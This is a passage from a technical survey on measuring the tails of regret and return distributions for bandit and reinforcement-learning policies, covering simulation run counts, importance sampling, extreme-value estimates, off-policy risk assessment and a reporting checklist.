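Fan and Glynn's remedy has the same trade-off between expected regret and failure probability. For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, both policies have a failure probability of about exp(−Δ/2 × leading regret). They spread the regret differently across problems because EL-F forces the same number of pulls whatever the gap. The table shows this for T = 10,000.

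| Gap | Lai–Robbins regret | Failure probability, optimized policy | Cost of forced pulls, EL-F | Failure probability, EL-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 184 | order 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 | about 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 37 | order 10⁻⁴ | 42 | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 18 | order 10⁻⁴ | 85 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

With a gap of 1, EL-F explores far more than it needs to. With a gap of 0.1, 85 pulls are too few to show reliably which arm is better, and the formula's value of 0.65 offers no protection. Expected regret is much higher than 8.5 in that case, because the constant C includes the regret from failed runs. By this estimate, EL-F has the lighter tail at this horizon only if the gap is above about 0.47.

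A policy like EL-F also can't perform well in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues cite a theorem by Hadiji and Stoltz which implies that if a scale-free policy has regret of order g(T) on fixed problems, its worst-case regret is at least of order T / g(T). For g(T) = (ln T)² and a million pulls, T / g(T) is about 5,200, compared with 1,000 for √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues' 2022 policy, by contrast, keeps worst-case regret near √T but has high regret on easy problems.

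Gupta and colleagues ran EL-F 1,024 times on each of six problems, with 10,000 pulls per run. The table covers two of the problems, each with four arms whose means are 5, 15, 25 and 40. The slower schedule is g(t) = (ln t · ln ln t)/4 and the faster one is (ln t)²/4. RDS is another scale-free policy that resamples past rewards.

| Policy | Gaussian, mean regret | Gaussian, median | Exponential, mean regret | Exponential, median |
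|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL-F, slower g, radius 0 | 498 | 450 | 24,255 | 450 |
| EL-F, slower g, radius 3 | 474 | 450 | 7,672 | 660 |
| EL-F, faster g, radius 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 5,611 | 1,650 |
| EL-F, faster g, radius 3 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 2,607 | 1,695 |
| RDS, less exploration | 1,425 | 1,425 | 2,018 | 1,810 |
| R-UCB, slower g | 3,313 | 75 | 56,385 | 120 |

Pulling each inferior arm once adds 35 + 25 + 15 = 75 to the regret. EL-F's median of 450 with the slower schedule therefore corresponds to six pulls of each, and 1,650 corresponds to 22. On the Gaussian problem, six pulls were nearly always enough, so the faster schedule more than tripled the mean regret. On the exponential problem, where rewards vary much more, six pulls were often too few, and the faster schedule cut the mean regret by about 77% with a radius of 0 and about 66% with a radius of 3.

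R-UCB's median of 75 on the Gaussian problem suggests that a typical run tried each inferior arm once and never returned to it. R-UCB's bonus does not adjust to the scale of the rewards, and here it was too small to matter. R-UCB had the lowest median regret in the table on both problems, but also the highest mean, because some runs settled on the wrong arm.

With the slower schedule, increasing the radius from 0 to 3 reduced EL-F's mean regret on the exponential problem by about two thirds and raised its median regret by less than half. The theory does not explain this benefit, because the guarantees are the same for every fixed radius. RDS had the lowest mean regret of the policies in the table on the exponential problem, though nobody has proved a bound on its regret tail.

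## Whether tails can be measured from simulations and logged data

Tail measures are useful only if someone can estimate the very low failure rates that can separate one policy from another, such as the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 40,000 in the earlier comparison of EL-F with an optimized policy. Gupta and colleagues ran each policy 1,024 times per problem. Even if none of those runs had gone badly wrong, the true failure rate could have been almost 0.3%, which is far higher than either of those rates.

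### How many simulated runs a tail needs

Someone with a simulator can run a policy n times and record the regret of each run. Let F̂(x) be the share of runs with regret of at most x, and F(x) the true probability. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest error at any x:

P(maxₓ |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = 1.36/√n. With 1,000 runs, the true distribution function is within 0.043 of the estimate everywhere, with 95% confidence. The 95th percentile of regret lies between about the 907th and 993rd lowest results. The bound gives no upper limit for the 99th percentile, because 0.99 + 0.043 is more than 1.

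The DKW band applies to all thresholds at once and allows the same error at each. This makes it wider than necessary in the tail, because a share near 0.01% varies much less between samples than a share near 50%. Choosing one threshold in advance and counting the runs above it takes far fewer runs. The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate a tail probability to within half its size, with 95% confidence.

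| Tail probability | Runs, DKW band | Runs, one threshold chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,950 | 290 |
| 1% | 74,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 740 million | 154,000 |

The last column corresponds to about 15 failures in each case. The number of runs needed grows like 1/p, where p is the failure probability, as *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes for engineering failures.

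An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never happening in 10,000 runs. *Safe Start* (2026) points out that the resulting estimate of zero is useless because it gives no idea of the event's true probability. With no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

CVaR has the same difficulty. Policy D has a regret of 40 in ordinary runs and 1,000 in the 0.5% of runs that fail, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 136. In a batch of 1,000 runs with k failures, the estimate is 40 + 19.2k. About 93% of batches have between two and nine failures, so the estimate usually falls between 78 and 213.

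These numbers are manageable for a simple bandit, since 154,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each come to about 1.5 billion pulls. They become a serious obstacle when each run is slow or expensive. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot, the Go2, that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

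### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating a different problem in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. If run i has probability pᵢ in the true problem and qᵢ in the simulated one, its weight is Wᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ. The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ · 1{run i fails},

where the last factor is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise.

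If drug 1 cures 60% of patients, the chance that none of the first ten recover is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Such an unlucky start could lead a policy to abandon the drug. If we simulate a cure rate of 20% instead, all ten patients fail to recover in 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of runs, and we weight each of those runs by (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The weighted average is again about 1 in 9,500. Estimating this chance to within 50% takes about 130 runs, compared with 147,000 for plain simulation.

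The method needs exact probabilities for both problems, and the simulated problem must be able to produce every kind of failure. The second condition is easy to violate in practice. A policy might also abandon drug 1 after a mediocre record, such as 30 recoveries in 60 patients. That exact record occurs about 3% of the time at the true cure rate, but only about once in six million runs at the simulated rate of 20%, where it would have a weight of about 190,000. An analyst would almost certainly never see such a run, and would report a failure rate that is far too low with no sign of the error.

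One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of runs from the true problem, which limits how large any weight can be. Another is to approach the rare event in stages. In the *cross-entropy method*, the analyst first finds a change to the problem that makes moderately bad runs common, then uses those runs to find a better change for worse ones. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, separate the search for failure regions from the fitting of a sampling distribution to them, and restrict that distribution so that the estimate has finite variance. Without such a restriction the variance can be infinite, for example if the true noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the simulated noise has the same mean but a variance below one half. They warn that even a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed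 number of samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, whose failures can come from their own random choices. The method changes the model's weights until the rare behaviour becomes common, then corrects for the change. The tests cover more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion.

### Sampling the steps that matter for CVaR

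If a simulator can start from any state, the analyst can also sample single steps instead of whole runs. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use this to estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy's return:

1. Sample every combination of state and action a few times, and fit a model of what happens next.
2. Use the model to calculate how much one observation of each combination would shift the CVaR estimate. Let σ_g be the standard deviation of this shift for combination g.
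3. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to σ_g, and spread the rest evenly.

The mean squared error is approximately Σ σ_g²/n_g, where n_g is the number of samples of combination g. Dividing the samples in proportion to σ_g minimises this error. In one constructed problem, ten combinations have the same mean, variance and frequency, but only one can produce returns below the CVaR cut-off. Dividing the samples in proportion to σ_g then gives a tenth of the error of dividing them equally.

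On CliffWalking, a small grid world where a wrong step can send the agent over a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps, and 41% lower than that of a method that sampled combinations according to how often the policy visits them.

If the initial samples miss a rare disaster, the method classifies the combination as harmless and hardly samples it again. Bourigault and colleagues therefore offer a version that averages their allocation with one based on visits. For a fixed problem, its error is at most twice the ideal in the limit of many samples, but this guarantee does not hold uniformly as the disaster becomes rarer.

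They also prove that CVaR moves exactly with the mean when the chance of anything other than the best return is below α. Policy D at α = 0.05 meets this condition, so any method that estimates its mean regret efficiently also estimates its CVaR efficiently.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

Extreme-value theory offers a different shortcut, which is to learn the shape of the tail from moderately bad outcomes and extend it to worse ones. For most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

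P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale is σ, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. A tail exponent of k corresponds to ξ = 1/k. If a share s of losses exceeds u, the estimates for a smaller share α are

VaR_α ≈ u + (σ/ξ)((s/α)^ξ − 1),

CVaR_α ≈ VaR_α + (σ + ξ(VaR_α − u)) / (1 − ξ).

The second formula requires ξ < 1, because otherwise the mean of the tail is infinite.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, and the best fit is σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5. At α = 0.001, a level that one of the 1,000 losses would reach on average, the estimated VaR is 100 and the estimated CVaR is 200. But with 100 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.15, and the CVaR would be 129 if ξ were 0.4 and 332 if it were 0.6. A lower threshold would supply more data, but the Pareto shape might then fit badly.

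Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, choose the threshold automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. They compared the resulting estimate with the average of the worst losses, at α = 0.001 and with up to 5,000 samples. In most of their settings, the extreme-value estimate was worse with few samples and better with more. A bandit policy that used it to choose among five arms showed the same pattern. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, estimate the bias caused by an imperfect fit and subtract it, which allows a lower threshold. They also derive a confidence interval that, unlike the usual intervals for CVaR, does not require the losses to have finite variance.

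The method is better suited to single rewards than to regret. An optimized policy with a tail exponent of 1 has ξ = 1, where the CVaR formula breaks down. Regret also cannot exceed the largest gap times T, so its tail has an abrupt cutoff that the fitted curve does not include. And if failures are a separate group of runs, as they are for policy D, the ordinary runs contain no information about them, so a tail fitted to runs with a regret of 40 gives no reason to predict a regret of 1,000.

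### Estimating risk from logged data

Hospitals often cannot try a new policy many times, but they may have records of past treatment under an old one. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how the new policy would perform. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, extend it from the average reward to a broad class of risk measures. In a contextual bandit, the policy sees some information x, such as a patient's test results, before it chooses an action a. The old policy chose a with probability β(a|x), and the new one would choose it with probability π(a|x). The method has four steps:

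1. **Reweight the rewards.** Give each logged reward the weight w = π(a|x)/β(a|x), so that actions the new policy favours count for more.
2. **Estimate the whole distribution.** For every y, let F̂(y) be the sum of the weights of rewards of at most y, divided by n. Replace any value above 1 by 1.
3. **Bound the error everywhere at once.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

   ε = 4w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2√(2w₂ ln(4/δ)/n),

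   where w_max is the largest possible weight and w₂ is the average squared weight.
4. **Read off the risk measures.** A measure is *L-Lipschitz* if changing the distribution function by at most ε changes the measure by at most Lε. For rewards between 0 and M, L is M for the mean, M/α for CVaR and 3M² for the variance.

The bounds in the last step hold simultaneously for any number of measures, because they all come from the same estimated distribution. An analyst can therefore look at several measures without weakening the guarantee.

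Suppose the old policy gave two drugs at random with equal probability, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy would give everyone drug 1. Patients who got drug 1 have a weight of 2 and the others 0. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, ε is 0.087, so the estimated mean is accurate to within 0.087. The error bound for CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20 times as large, or 1.7, which is more than the whole range of outcomes. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 7,700 patients for the mean and 2.8 million for CVaR. The actual error in CVaR would usually be much smaller than its bound, since about 250 patients on drug 1 fall in the worst 5% of that drug's outcomes.

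The guarantee also weakens quickly when the two policies differ. If the old policy gave drug 1 to only 1% of patients, the weights rise to 100 and ε to 0.77. If it never gave drug 1, the records contain no information about that drug.

VaR is not Lipschitz, because it can jump where the distribution function is flat. The error band still gives an interval for VaR, but Huang and colleagues could not say in general whether that interval shrinks with more data, or how fast.

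They also propose a *doubly robust* estimate, which corrects a model of the rewards with the weighted data. Its proven error bound is looser, at 0.53 in the example with equal probabilities, but it can be more accurate in practice. They tested both estimates on two classification datasets, treating each possible label as an action. On the first, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting alone to reach the same error. On the second, the model was poor when data were scarce, so the doubly robust estimate was initially worse than reweighting but became better as the data grew. In the main experiments, they report CVaR only at α = 0.5, the average of the worse half of rewards, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters.

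Off-Policy Risk Assessment describes the reward from one decision by a fixed policy. The regret of a learning policy depends on a whole sequence of decisions, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the log contains random choices between two drugs, a policy like UCB would match all of the first 30 choices about once in a billion runs. It is more practical to estimate each drug's outcomes from the log and then simulate the learning policy on those estimates. The simulation can be as long as necessary, but any rare outcome missing from the log will also be missing from the simulation.

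### Return distributions in reinforcement learning

Several papers from 2026 study how much data it takes to estimate the distribution of a policy's return. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network f(s, a, u) that takes a quantile level u as an input, along with the state s and action a. It can therefore estimate any quantile instead of a fixed set. Starting from an initial guess, each round does the following:

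1. For each logged step from s to s′ with reward r, draw an action a′ from the new policy and a random level u.
2. Compute r + γf(s′, a′, u), which is one random return according to the current network.
3. Train the next network to predict the quantiles of these returns.

They measure error by the average absolute difference between matching quantiles, the Wasserstein distance W₁. With N logged steps, the error is at most of order

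N^(−β/(2β+d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where β describes how smooth the quantile function is and d is the number of inputs. With β = 2 and d = 6, the rate is N^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. Earlier work had found the same rate for the mean alone, and Kuang and colleagues conclude that the full distribution takes no larger a sample than the mean.

The main conditions for the result are that the log covers the situations the new policy would reach, each round's target is smooth enough for the network to approximate, and returns have a well-behaved density near the quantiles. In tests on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, the error fell as the log grew and was larger when fewer of the logged actions came from the policy being evaluated.

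Most of the other tests concern the mean. With heavy-tailed rewards in a one-step problem, averaging 32 estimated quantiles gave a mean squared error of 0.0009, against 0.0113 for a network trained on the mean. In hospital records of sepsis patients, the method separated a trained treatment policy from three simple ones more clearly than a mean-based method did. Neither test shows that the method can find rare bad outcomes.

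Cheng and colleagues study problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the analyst can draw n samples of each state-action pair. For m quantiles, they prove that the largest error in any quantile is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. They also derive confidence intervals for averages of smooth functions of the return. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 83% to 86% of the time with 10 samples per pair, and 93% to 95% of the time with 100. These intervals don't apply to the probability that the return falls below a threshold, because that probability is the average of a function with a jump.

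Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, determine when the factor of √m is necessary. They use the distances

W_p = (∫₀¹ |difference between the u-quantiles|^p du)^(1/p),

which give more weight to the largest errors as p increases. W_∞ is the largest error in any quantile. Their results depend on how likely rewards are near the ends of their range:

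| Reward density | Distance | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Above a positive constant everywhere | Every W_p, including W_∞ | 1/√n |
| Falls to zero at both ends | W₁ to W₂ | 1/√n |
| Falls to zero at both ends | W_p with p above 2 | m^(1/2 − 1/p) / √n |

They also construct a problem with two states in which no estimator can avoid the growth in the last row, apart from logarithmic factors.

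### Whether the whole distribution costs no more than the mean

The claim by Kuang and colleagues is about W₁, which a rare disaster barely changes. Suppose a drug adds 5 years of healthy life for nearly everyone but kills 1 patient in 10,000, who loses 40 years. An estimate that leaves out the deaths is off by 45/10,000 = 0.0045 years in both W₁ and the mean, but by 45 years in CVaR at α = 0.0001.

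In general, the error in CVaR can be as large as W₁/α, because W₁ averages over all quantiles and CVaR only over the worst share α. If W₁ shrinks like 1/√n, keeping the CVaR error below a fixed limit may take a sample proportional to 1/α². The W₂ result gives a better guarantee because the CVaR error is at most W₂/√α, so the sample only has to grow like 1/α. Using Wₚ with a higher p does not help when the reward density falls to zero at the ends. With m = 1/α quantiles, about the number needed to represent the tail, the factors for m and α combine to 1/√α for every p, so the required sample is again proportional to 1/α, as in plain simulation.

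Only the first row of the table supports the claim in the extreme tail. In that row, the error in even the lowest quantile shrinks like 1/√n, however many quantiles there are. But the result requires rewards near the worst possible value to be reasonably common, which rules out the rare disasters that make tails hard to estimate. A tiny positive density near the worst value technically meets this condition, though the constant in the bound can then be very large.

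The full distribution can be learned at the same rate as the mean if the aim is a small average error across quantiles. But without strong assumptions about the tail, estimating what happens in the worst 0.01% of cases still requires enough data to include several of them.

### What to report

For a bandit policy in simulation, this evidence supports a short procedure:

1. **Define failure before running anything.** In the drug trial, it could be a regret above 500 in 10,000 patients. State the horizon, the reward distributions and how the policy was tuned.
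2. **Choose the number of runs from the failure rate that matters.** If the highest acceptable rate is p, a test needs at least 3/p runs, all without failure, to show with 95% confidence that the policy meets it. About 15/p runs are better. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a policy that fails half that often would pass a test of 3,000 runs only 22% of the time, but would pass one of 15,000 runs 66% of the time.
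3. **Report the number of failures and an exact binomial interval.** Five failures in 1,000 runs is a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.16% to 1.16%.
4. **Report the mean and several quantiles, with intervals.** The intervals can come from the sorted results, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The table gives approximate ranks for 30,000 runs, counting from the lowest regret.
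5. **Keep extrapolations separate.** Report importance-sampling and extreme-value estimates alongside the direct counts, and check the method on a less extreme threshold that ordinary simulation can reach. For logged data, also give the largest weight and the number of observations in the tail.

| Quantile of regret | Rank of the estimate | Ranks of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15,000 | 14,830 to 15,170 |
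| 95th percentile | 28,500 | 28,426 to 28,574 |
| 99th percentile | 29,700 | 29,666 to 29,734 |
| 99.9th percentile | 29,970 | 29,959 to 29,981 |
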